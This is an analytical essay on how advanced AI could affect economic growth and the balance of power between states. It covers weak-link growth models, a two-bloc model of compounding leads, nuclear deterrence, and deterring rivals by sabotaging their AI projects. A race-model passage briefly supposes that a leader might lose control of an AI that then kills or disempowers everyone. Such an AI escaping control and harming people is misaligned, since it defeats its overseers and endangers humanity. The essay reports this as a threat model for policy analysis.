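Many growth economists do not expect even very capable AI to raise growth dramatically. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones of Stanford, who points out that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. American growth stayed near 2% over that period.

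Jones's explanation is that production consists of "weak links", tasks that all have to be done and that can't easily stand in for one another. A law firm that can draft a contract in a second still has to wait for the client to read it. In a simple version, total output is

output = 1 ÷ (average of 1 ÷ amount done, taken over all tasks)

An economy that performs one unit of every task has an output of 1. If machines then do half of the tasks in unlimited amounts, while the same workers continue to do the other half, output only doubles. It rises tenfold when machines do 90% of the tasks and a hundredfold at 99%. Output rises more if the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks (fourfold when machines do half), but most of the gain still comes when few tasks are left for workers. Jones (2026) therefore argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that machines must take over the vast majority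 of weak links before growth accelerates much.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Most American productivity growth came from handing more tasks to machines. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would have disappeared. In their model, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has.

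The model thus allows explosive growth, though it builds slowly. The numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to work out which tasks firms had automated in which year, a step they call "heroic". Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even the fast case, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, assumes automation comes too late. It expects growth of at least 30% by then. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over new tasks quickly enough.

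Both sides therefore accept that bottlenecks exist, and they disagree mainly about how long the last tasks will still require humans. In the simple formula, a country that automates 95% of its tasks multiplies its output by 20, and one that automates 99% multiplies it by 100. Two rivals with identical AI could therefore end up with very different output if one kept rules that require human work, such as a human signature on building permits.

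### Slow adoption

A machine that could do a task doesn't raise output until somebody uses it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, and they expect adoption to take decades because people, firms and institutions change slowly. Electric motors, the usual precedent, took about forty years to become dominant in American factories because owners gained little until they had rearranged the buildings and the work.

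The 69 leading economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* between October 2025 and February 2026 gave similar reasons for expecting modest growth. They gave a 14% chance to a rapid-progress scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, the median economist forecast growth of just 3.5% in 2050, compared with 2.5% across all scenarios. They cited long delays before new technologies raise productivity, shortages of chips and energy, ageing populations and wars.

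Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little effect by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect only 3.5% growth in 2050. By then, firms would have had the robots for twenty years, and those that used them would have been underselling those that didn't. Robots that can do nearly all industrial work are close to the machines in the growth formula above, so anyone who expects 3.5% has to believe that some bottleneck will last two decades. The economists were quite unsure of their forecast, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for 2050.

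Delay can matter more for relative power than for growth. ChatGDP, an economics blog, models a poorer country that automates along the same path as a rich one, ten years later. At 2% growth, the ten-year delay leaves the poorer country's output 18% lower than it would have been. At 18% growth, the blog's assumption for a fully automated economy, the same delay leaves it about 81% lower.

Part of the delay comes from wages. In the blog's example, a robot costs $50,000 a year to run. That saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, where a worker costs $2,000. If a country's ratio of machine costs to wages is ten times less favourable, and machine costs halve every three years, automation becomes worthwhile there about ten years later. ChatGDP counts China among the leading economies, so the delay from wages has little bearing on China and the United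 States. It matters more for the countries that each might want in its bloc.

### Epoch AI's model and the White House paper

Two well-known attempts to quantify automation's effect on economic growth give very different impressions. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduced a computer model in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. In the model, growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3%.

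In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that growth in their model can exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks. The model's default settings already include weak links that limit growth fairly strongly. They then added more obstacles: developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who can't move to new tasks. Growth still reached 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

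Some of the results are hard to believe, as Potlogea and Ho say. The default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely, and imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes several omissions. The model leaves out inventions unrelated to AI, which would make growth faster. It also leaves out the robots that physical work would require and the regulations that could reserve some jobs for people, both of which would make growth slower.

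The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, took a more cautious approach. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI could cause a second split like the original Great Divergence, when industrial countries pulled away from the rest of the world. It collects published estimates of how much AI will raise GDP, which range from 1% to more than 45%.

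That range mixes total increases in the size of the economy with a yearly growth rate. Eight of the nine estimates are total increases, six of them within eight to ten years and two in the long run. Goldman Sachs's figure of 7% adds roughly 0.7 percentage points to yearly growth, and the top of the highest ten-year range, 45%, adds about 3.8. The economist Robin Hanson's estimate, also 45%, is a yearly growth rate for an economy with machines that can do all human tasks. At that rate, the economy would be about 41 times as large after a decade. The Council mentions Hanson's result but leaves AGI outside the scope of its analysis.

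The Council also says that AI-related investment added 1.3% to GDP at an annual rate in the first half of 2025, and that this seems to rule out the lowest estimates. It doesn't, because a new data centre adds to GDP in the year a firm builds it, even if nobody ever uses it, while the low estimates concern how much AI will raise productivity afterwards.

Neither document can answer the question in the Council's title. Epoch AI's model includes full automation but treats the world as one economy, run by a single planner for everyone's benefit, so it cannot show one state pulling ahead of another. The Council compares investment and growth in the United States, China and Europe, but only for AI that falls well short of AGI. To forecast how AGI would change the balance between states, a forecaster would need a model with at least two economies that trade with each other and adopt AGI at different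 times.

### What the data show, and what would settle it

In US economic data for 2025, AI appears mainly as investment. Spending on information-processing equipment and software grew at an annual rate of 28% in the first half of that year, compared with 5.5% in 2024, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. Productivity responds more slowly, because firms first have to adopt a technology and reorganise their work around it. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s.

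Labour's share of income is more direct evidence on the machine-labour argument, because in Trammell and Korinek's model it falls towards zero as machines replace workers. But many other things affect that share, including profits in industries that use little AI. It has been falling in the United States since about 2000, long before AI could do much work, so a further small drop would be weak evidence for the argument.

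These figures look more like an investment boom than a growth explosion, which is probably what both sides would have expected. In the weak-links model, little happens until automation is nearly complete, and Davidson's equation gives the larger country only 4% growth after 25 years. A few years of productivity growth near 2%, about the post-war average, would count against the most aggressive forecasts, such as GATE's default settings, but would be only weak evidence against the claim that growth will explode in the 2040s.

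Some observations would be more informative, the simplest being productivity after the investment boom ends. If growth drops when firms stop building data centres, most of it came from the spending itself. If output per hour grows faster while investment levels off, most of the growth is coming from what the machines produce.

The share of spending that goes to tasks AI took over several years ago, such as routine translation, is another good indicator. If tasks are weak links, that share falls as the tasks become much cheaper, because people buy only a little more of them. If cheap machine work can replace other things, people buy so much more of it that the share rises. Total spending on AI can't be used to tell these cases apart, because it also rises whenever AI takes over new tasks.

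Forecasters could also compare growth with the share of tasks that machines do. If AI had automated 40% of tasks and growth were still 3%, even the version of GATE with the extra obstacles would be badly wrong. Conversely, several years of US growth above 7% would be outside the economists' range for a world of rapid AI progress. But nobody measures the automated share of tasks well, and a statistical office that started now would need several years of figures before anyone could use them.

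Robot production offers a more direct test, because the explosive case depends on A, the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Engineers could measure how long a set of factories, mines and power stations takes to produce a second set, and how many hours of human work that requires. If both numbers fall quickly, explosive growth becomes much more likely, even while GDP looks normal.

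None of these would show that one country can outgrow the others. To test that, forecasters would have to compare countries with similar AI and similar levels of automation, and check whether larger economies and trading blocs grow faster than smaller ones.

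## Whether a lead in AI lasts and becomes military dominance

On Davidson's argument, one country can outgrow the rest only if the others fail to copy its technology in time. Analysts usually state a lead in AI in months, meaning the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. How much those months are worth depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, then

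leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L ÷ D)

| Capability doubles every | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 1 year | 1.26 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.59 | 4 |
| 2 months | 4 | 64 |

An economy that grows 2.3% a year doubles in about 30 years, so the top row describes ordinary growth, where a one-year lead gives almost no advantage. In the bottom row, the same lead leaves the follower with 1/64 of the leader's capability. Nobody has a good unit for "capability", and a ratio of 64 doesn't necessarily mean 64 times the military power. But people who agree that China is a few months behind can still disagree about whether the gap matters, because they expect different doubling times.

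The lag can change too. If AI speeds up copying as much as invention, L shrinks along with D and the ratio stays the same. The ratio rises if AI speeds up copying less than invention.

### How followers catch up

Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists several ways to copy a breakthrough quickly: espionage, leaked weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), clever training on older hardware, and distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one). A follower can also read published research, take products apart and buy some of the same chips. Espionage may be fairly easy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that a state needs only an undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack to spy on most AI companies.

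A follower with good AI might not have to steal the leader's discoveries. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) points out that an algorithm or a trick of applied physics is a fact about the world, which a capable enough AI could work out for itself. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, but outsiders later discovered it themselves.

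Besides using secrecy and export controls, the leader may have more computing power. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China had 15%. Segal adds that if models keep needing enormous amounts of computing power and can improve themselves, the countries behind these two may never catch up.

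Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give some evidence of how fast followers now catch up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?* put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gave a historical range of six to 18 months. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, even unintentionally.

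Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so these figures also give some indication of the American lead, though they probably understate it. They leave out any stronger models that companies keep for their own use, and a country that downloads a model still needs the chips to run millions of copies. The gap also reflects a period in which American companies sold access to their best models. If a company kept its best model inside its own laboratory, followers could not distil it.

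### Whether automated research leaks

Davidson expects leading companies to sell their AI, and the products it designs, worldwide. Very capable AI is most valuable when it can direct many workers and machines, and most of the world's workers and machines are outside any one country. Each sale gives foreign engineers something to copy. Keeping the technology at home would therefore take a large, coordinated effort, probably by the government.

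Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied that people leak, spy and reverse-engineer at human speed. He argued that if the leader's research ran at 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and anything a follower copied would already be obsolete. He also expects fewer leaks once AI systems do the research, because hardly any humans would know the secrets and a human spy couldn't join a team made up of AI systems.

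The two had made different assumptions about the follower's AI. Davidson had assumed AI of similar quality on both sides, so that copying would speed up along with invention, while Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leader had superintelligence. Davidson then accepted that at the pace of AI 2027, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Under those conditions, Germany, using Chinese AI, could well be too slow to copy American technology.

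They still disagreed about what would happen next. Davidson thought that followers would roughly match the leader's AI once software progress slowed, and might then have years to catch up while everyone built factories and robots. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half of the world's useful machinery by then. Davidson answered that this might require the leader's stock of machines to double in under three months, soon after the software breakthrough.

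Kokotajlo's argument about spies is persuasive for a laboratory that has already automated its research. It is weaker for the year or two before that, when the laboratory must keep a six-month lead while hundreds of people still know how the systems work.

### When a head start compounds

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, built the kind of model that the White House and Epoch AI lacked, with two competing blocs. Sytsma tracked the gap between them in the quality of their AI (x) and in how widely their economies use it (z). When chips are plentiful and any outside advantage has faded, the core of the model is

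yearly change in x = a·x + b·z

yearly change in z = c·x + d·z

If a is negative, the gap in quality shrinks by itself as the follower copies. If a is positive, better AI widens the gap by speeding up AI research. The number d does the same job for the gap in use. The number b measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and c how much better AI encourages wider use. The lead dies out only if

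a + d < 0 and a × d > b × c

For example, Sytsma describes a "scaling wall" in which a and d are both −0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. Here a × d is 0.0625 and b × c is only 0.005, so the follower catches up. In a "flywheel" case, a and d are both −0.2 while b and c are both 0.9. Here a × d is 0.04 and b × c is 0.81, so the lead grows, even though the follower copies fast enough to close about 18% of the quality gap each year, other things equal. A lead can therefore last without an intelligence explosion if using the AI makes it improve enough.

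Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and the model's other inputs drawn at random. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start was. A longer head start mainly made the gap larger. Where investment responded quickly, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month head start.

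Those percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for the parameter *a*, so they should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which meant that about 62% of the runs had self-improving AI, and those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. A forecaster who thinks self-improvement is unlikely should expect far fewer gaps of that size.

Sytsma's tests of late resistance are more useful. They let the follower act once the leader was five times richer, using measures to slow the leader's research and chip supply. Medium-strength measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases without self-improving AI, though there were only about 80 such cases. With self-improving AI, they prevented it in 6% of cases. So a follower that believes the leader's AI is improving itself has a strong reason to act early.

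### Inventing and adopting

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that great powers rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, and that invention matters less than most people think. Germany was ahead in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy after training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and spreading machine tools across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan was ahead in parts of electronics, but the United States gained more from computers by using them more widely.

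Armed forces have the same difficulty. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An AI might design a brilliant drone swarm, but somebody still has to build the factories, settle thousands of small choices and get rival parts of an organisation to agree.

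How far wider adoption can make up for a lag in capability also depends on the doubling time. Suppose the leader is four months ahead but uses AI for 40% of the work AI could do, while the follower uses it for 60%. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is 1.26 times as capable as the follower's. The leader's effective strength is then 0.4 × 1.26, or 0.50, and the follower is ahead with 0.6. If capability doubles every two months, the leader's AI is four times as capable, so its effective strength is 0.4 × 4, or 1.6, and the follower is far behind despite its wider adoption.

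Ding's cases also come from technologies that people took decades to learn to use. AI that could do engineers' work might install itself much faster, but it couldn't so easily speed up a parliament or an officer corps that doesn't want to change.

### From a race to dominance, war or loss of control

In a stark model from 2025, the United States and China race to superintelligence with heavy government backing and no agreement between them. Once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead grows until it has a decisive strategic advantage. The leader may fail to gain this advantage if it loses control of its AI, which would then kill or permanently disempower everyone, or if a follower sees that it is losing and attacks first. Smaller countries have little influence. They can ally with one side and hope that it wins, keeps control of its AI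 and treats them well afterwards.

It is uncertain whether the United States and China will race to superintelligence. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States could keep a general technological advantage over China without such a race.

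Governments might also stay out of a race for selfish reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest if losing control would be costly enough. A simplified calculation shows why. Let G be the gain from winning, C the cost of losing control, and q the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. If the rival has paused, racing alone pays only when

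(1 − q) × G > q × C

When q is 10%, a state whose rival pauses should pause too if losing control would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. When q is 30%, the threshold drops to 2.3 times. But if the rival is already racing, pausing gives little protection, because the rival's AI could also escape control. Fear of losing control can therefore sustain a pause more easily than it can start one.

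### Does one decisive factor make forecasting easier?

The same 2025 model comes with the surprising claim that fast AI progress should make geopolitics easier to predict. Access to AI would outweigh population, geography and every other factor, so forecasters would only need to follow that access. If progress stalled, they would have to weigh many causes again, as they usually do.

If one factor outweighs the others, a forecaster can more easily make the conditional forecast that whoever automates AI research first will dominate, but predicting who that will be becomes harder because small errors matter much more. Suppose a forecaster expects the United States to be four months ahead of China when AI takes over AI research, with a range from eight months behind to 16 months ahead. If capability doubles every year, American capability will be between 0.63 and 2.5 times China's. If it doubles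 every two months, the same estimate of the lead gives a range from one sixteenth to 256 times.

Which of the model's three endings occurs also depends on more than one factor. Whether a follower attacks depends on what it can see and what it believes, and whether the leader keeps control depends on how hard the AI is to control. Someone who is 75% sure that the United States will lead, and who sees a 20% chance of an attack and a 30% chance that the leader loses control if there is no attack, should put the chance of American dominance at 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 42%.

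Two contributors to the collection from Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster AI race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long, uncertain period before AGI, when states misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but states that believe the winner takes everything have a strong reason to hide their progress.

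Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, goes further, arguing in AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no state can be confident of winning. Experts disagree even about what current systems can do. New algorithms keep upsetting forecasts based on computing power, and weapons often perform unexpectedly in war. A state also can't be sure what its rival knows. The Chinese hacking operation Volt Typhoon was inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered it in 2023.

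Drexler accepts that one side might eventually become strong enough to dominate. Drexler's view is compatible with the race model, because a race can have a decisive winner whom nobody could have predicted. A forecaster who combines them can be highly confident that the outcome will be lopsided but will have little confidence about which side it will favor. Drexler is also more confident about the order in which some capabilities will arrive than about who will have them first. Secure software should come early because AI is already good at programming, while mass production of new defensive systems should come late because it needs factories.

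It is less clear whether uncertainty would restrain governments. Drexler hopes it will push them towards cooperation, since nobody should risk national survival on a race they may lose. But a government can race without expecting to win because it fears the consequences of not racing.

### Does AI favour the attacker?

A country with much better AI still has to turn it into a military advantage that its rivals can't block. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more in a contest, this often helps attackers at first and defenders later. In a ground war, for example, a small defending army leaves gaps that attackers can slip through. Once the defender can cover the whole front, adding troops on both sides tends to help the defender.

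Software flaws follow a similar pattern. Suppose a system has N flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which on average number

N × p × (1 − p)

If a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have an independent probability p of finding any given flaw, the attacker can expect to find 9 flaws that the defender misses when p is 10%. That number is 25 when p is 50%, 9 again when p is 90%, and about one when p is 99%. If better AI raises p equally for both sides, the system becomes less safe until p reaches 50%, and safer after that.

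A lead changes this a great deal. If the attacker finds 90 of 100 flaws and the defender finds 50, the attacker has 45 to use. If the defender has the better AI and the figures are reversed, the attacker has five. The calculation also assumes that defenders fix what they find, which often takes a long time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) reports a test in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Power grids and water systems are harder to update than browsers, and some run software whose maker no longer exists.

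Fearon thinks that AGI would probably favour defence in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground and better targeting makes this deadlier. But Fearon's main argument concerns nuclear weapons. To dominate a nuclear power, the leader in AI would need either to destroy all its weapons in one strike or to stop nearly all of them on their way. Both require thousands of things to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 hidden launchers would destroy them all only 37% of the time.

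The target also has many cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, random movements, and command systems disconnected from outside networks. It could even smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is fairly safe from invasion because it can destroy cities. The American economy is roughly a thousand times larger than North Korea's, so even the hundredfold gap in Sytsma's simulations would not by itself let the leading country conquer a nuclear power.

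Fearon's confidence rests partly on the target having time to respond. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so that the next ten years would bring a century of progress. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on submarines being hard to find.

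The example also weakens the 37% calculation, because the chances would no longer be independent. A sensor that can find one submarine can probably find most of the others. But after the scientific discovery, a state would still have to build the sensors and place them across an ocean, and the same research could help others hide submarines. The danger is greatest if one state gets both the science and the factories several years before anyone else. Even then, its rival might have time to move some weapons to lorries or aircraft. It might also have time to put submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, as one colleague suggested to Fearon, because hostile navies can't follow them there.

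Leaders might not share Fearon's view. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that a state may attack because it believes its rival will soon be able to disarm it with a first strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count missiles, so two states could go to war, each expecting to win. A forecast of war therefore has to predict what governments will believe about AI, which may be harder than predicting how AI will develop.

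### When a follower might attack

Pruet and colleagues compare two cases to show when a follower has a motive for preventive war. If AI improves gradually, a state that is behind loses a little each year, and attacking would cost it more than waiting. If AI improves abruptly, waiting could cost it everything. In simple terms, an attack is worth its cost to the follower when

chance that the rival will dominate × chance that the attack prevents it × loss from being dominated > cost of attacking

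If the first chance is 30% and the second is 50%, the follower has to think domination at least 6.7 times as bad as the consequences of an attack. Almost nothing would be that much worse than a full nuclear exchange, but many outcomes would be that much worse than a cyberattack that ruins a few months of training.

This low cost is the basis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that any state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation will deter it. The rivals would have a motive even if they trusted the leader's intentions, because they would also suffer if it lost control of its AI.

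The threats escalate in steps. A state begins by spying on the project, and can then tamper with it secretly, for instance by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the superpowers are already in this situation, because sabotaging a project is much easier than protecting it. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the construction.

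Deciding when to act is a serious difficulty, because a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like one for an ordinary commercial product, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection from Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a state's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI systems do the inspecting and report only whether a site is following the rules. They call the proposal speculative, and it would require both sides to trust the inspecting AI.

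Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because a state won't fear a punishment that it mistakes for bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but they also recommend attacks that look like ordinary failures, since training runs are unpredictable. States can do both by announcing a general policy and hiding the individual attacks. A government whose training run fails for innocent reasons might then blame its rival and retaliate.

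Fearon's argument creates a further problem for MAIM. If nuclear weapons would still protect a follower from a superintelligent rival, the follower has little reason to risk a war by bombing data centres, and its threat to do so is hard to believe. The threat becomes credible when leaders think AI could neutralize their nuclear deterrent. MAIM is therefore most likely to work among governments that reject Fearon's argument, and those governments are also the most likely to start a preventive war. Defenders of MAIM can answer that cyberattacks carry a low enough risk to be a credible threat in either case.

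Sabotage may only delay the target, which still has its researchers and probably copies of its models. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff shouldn't last for decades, and hope that states will use it to agree on inspections. The length of the delay depends on the pace of progress. A single six-month delay cancels a six-month lead if the follower keeps working. If progress depends more on algorithms than on enormous data centres, the target could resume work at a site its rivals haven't found.

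A lead could weaken the follower's threat of sabotage. Kokotajlo expects a country that is further into an intelligence explosion to be much harder to hack, which would leave the follower with missiles instead of cyberattacks. A follower that expects this has a reason to attack while the lead is small, but that is also when it has the least evidence that the leader is about to dominate.

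## Competition for resources when the total can grow enormously

A follower has less reason to attack if it expects to become very rich without a war. Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that AI could create this expectation. If AI could multiply the world's usable resources by a thousand, each state would gain far more from the expansion than from taking its rival's share, so it would have a strong reason not to endanger that expansion.

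Drexler assumes the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same. Under this assumption, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

### What a larger total changes

Suppose two states each hold half of a total of 1, and the total is about to grow to 1,000. If they keep equal shares, each goes from 0.5 to 500, a gain of ln(1,000), or 6.91, in logarithmic utility. A state that also raised its share to 90% would gain a further ln(900 ÷ 500), or 0.59. Peaceful growth with equal shares would therefore provide 92% of that state's total gain.

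But the larger share is worth just as much as before. With a total of 1, moving from 50% to 90% also adds ln(1.8), or 0.59. To see whether growth makes a state more careful, one has to look at what it could lose. A gamble is worth taking only if

chance of failure < gain ÷ (gain + loss)

If a failed gamble leaves the state with 10% of the total, the loss is ln(5), or 1.61, and the highest acceptable risk is 0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 1.61), or 27%. This limit is the same whether the total is 1 or 1,000. If failure instead destroys the expansion to 1,000 and leaves the state with its original 0.5, the loss is 6.91 and the highest acceptable risk falls to 8%.

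| Growth in the total | Acceptable risk if the loser keeps 10% | Acceptable risk if failure destroys the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 27% | 59% |
| 2 times | 27% | 46% |
| 10 times | 27% | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 27% | 8% |
| 1 billion times | 27% | 3% |

Abundance therefore makes states more careful only if conflict would destroy it. A war that wrecked factories and power stations probably would. A leader that could take over its rival's machines with a cyberattack might keep the expansion intact, and the risk it would accept would stay at 27%. So the prospect of abundance is more likely to restrain a follower, whose best option is sabotage, than a leader close to a decisive strategic advantage.

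Drexler's argument also requires governments to foresee the expansion and treat it as a single decision. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. A government that considers only the next doubling, and expects to lose nothing more if the gamble fails, would accept a 46% risk each time.

In a footnote, Drexler concedes that the logarithm doesn't describe very well how people value money. It treats going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 as equal to going from $100 million to $200 million, but most people who live on $100,000 would care far more about the first step. Drexler concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which someone views it. That strengthens the argument at first, because the step from 500 to 900 looks small to a state that now has 0.5. If value flattened as fast as −1 ÷ resources, for example, the acceptable risk of destroying the expansion would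 be only about 0.04%. But once both states have 500, they would judge from that new position, and 900 could look attractive again.

### Wealth, rank and weapons

Some governments may want resources without limit, for instance to spread an ideology or support the largest possible population. If such a government values each extra unit as much as the last, it would accept a 44% risk of destroying the thousandfold expansion. Drexler replies that some desires are easy to satisfy, and that information, which many people can use at once, will make up more of what people want. That seems right for most consumers, but governments can have different aims.

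Rank is a more serious problem. A state that cares only about the ratio between its holdings and its rival's loses nothing if the expansion fails for both, so any chance of winning is worth taking. Many states probably care about both wealth and rank. Suppose a state values its position at

ln(own resources) − ½ × ln(rival's resources)

Its acceptable risk is then 29% instead of 8%. Drexler answers that great wealth makes inequality easier to bear, since everyone can live well even if some have much more. He accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem, which is a large concession because strategic competition is about relative power.

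A government with modest aims may still fear a rival that can outspend it nine to one. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that a much larger industrial base could build much larger nuclear arsenals. Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* acknowledges that abundance weakens the motive for conflict but does not provide security. It argues that a state's wealth threatens others only if used to attack them, so states would also need effective defences and ways to check on each other.

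The abundance argument has some historical support. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that as incomes rise, wars become less likely and societies spend more on safety. But those incomes rose over decades, usually without one great power outgrowing another a hundredfold. We can therefore infer little from this evidence about a period when everyone gets richer but relative power changes every year.

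### Who would own the new resources?

Drexler's example starts with two states that already have shares, but much of a thousandfold expansion would have to come from resources that nobody owns. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, people use energy at a rate equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. They could use a hundred times more by collecting the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts, but a thousandfold increase would take roughly a tenth of all that sunlight. Fusion wouldn't remove the limit, because its waste heat would warm the Earth. If fusion produced half as much power as the planet receives from the Sun, temperatures would rise by tens of degrees.

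Nearly all of the Sun's energy misses the Earth, which intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion. In the Forethought article on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson argues that a state could use a temporary lead to claim most of the solar system. Even if states claimed resources only in proportion to their economies, those claims could make a temporary lead permanent.

When two countries divide resources in proportion to their output, their shares can depend heavily on the date. In Davidson's growth equation, the two countries start with outputs of 1 and 0.5, and each can grow to 100. If they divide the solar system at the start, the larger one gets 67%. If they divide it in year 45, it gets 92%, and in year 49 it gets 98%. By year 100 the smaller country has caught up, so each gets half. To predict the split, a forecaster who knew both growth paths exactly would still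 need to know when space industry becomes practical.

Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the new resources. Other countries would see the danger and might resist while they still could. The leading country might reassure them with a believable promise to respect their sovereignty, or move too fast for them to resist.

If the first mover does take nearly everything, abundance no longer reduces the incentive to strike. Suppose the total grows to 1,000 and the first mover gets 99% of it. A state that waits while its rival moves ends up with 10. A state that strikes to get there first ends up with 990 if it succeeds, or its original 0.5 if the conflict destroys the expansion. The state would then accept up to a 61% risk of destroying the expansion, compared with 8% when the alternative was an equal share.

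MacAskill and Moorhouse offer Russia as a precedent. Between the mid-1500s and 1900, it expanded its territory about fiftyfold, partly through better military technology, and they attribute much of its power today to that land. But Russia had to conquer the people who already lived there. Territory lasts longer than a technological lead, but its owner still has to use it well. Russia has the largest territory of any country but a smaller economy than Germany's.

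### How much a head start is worth in space

Very fast expansion is physically possible once machines can copy themselves. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how long it would take to turn Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. They started with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet, powering machines that mine the surface and launch the material. That material becomes more collectors, which power more mining. If each batch takes five years to become working collectors, the machines dismantle the planet in about 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

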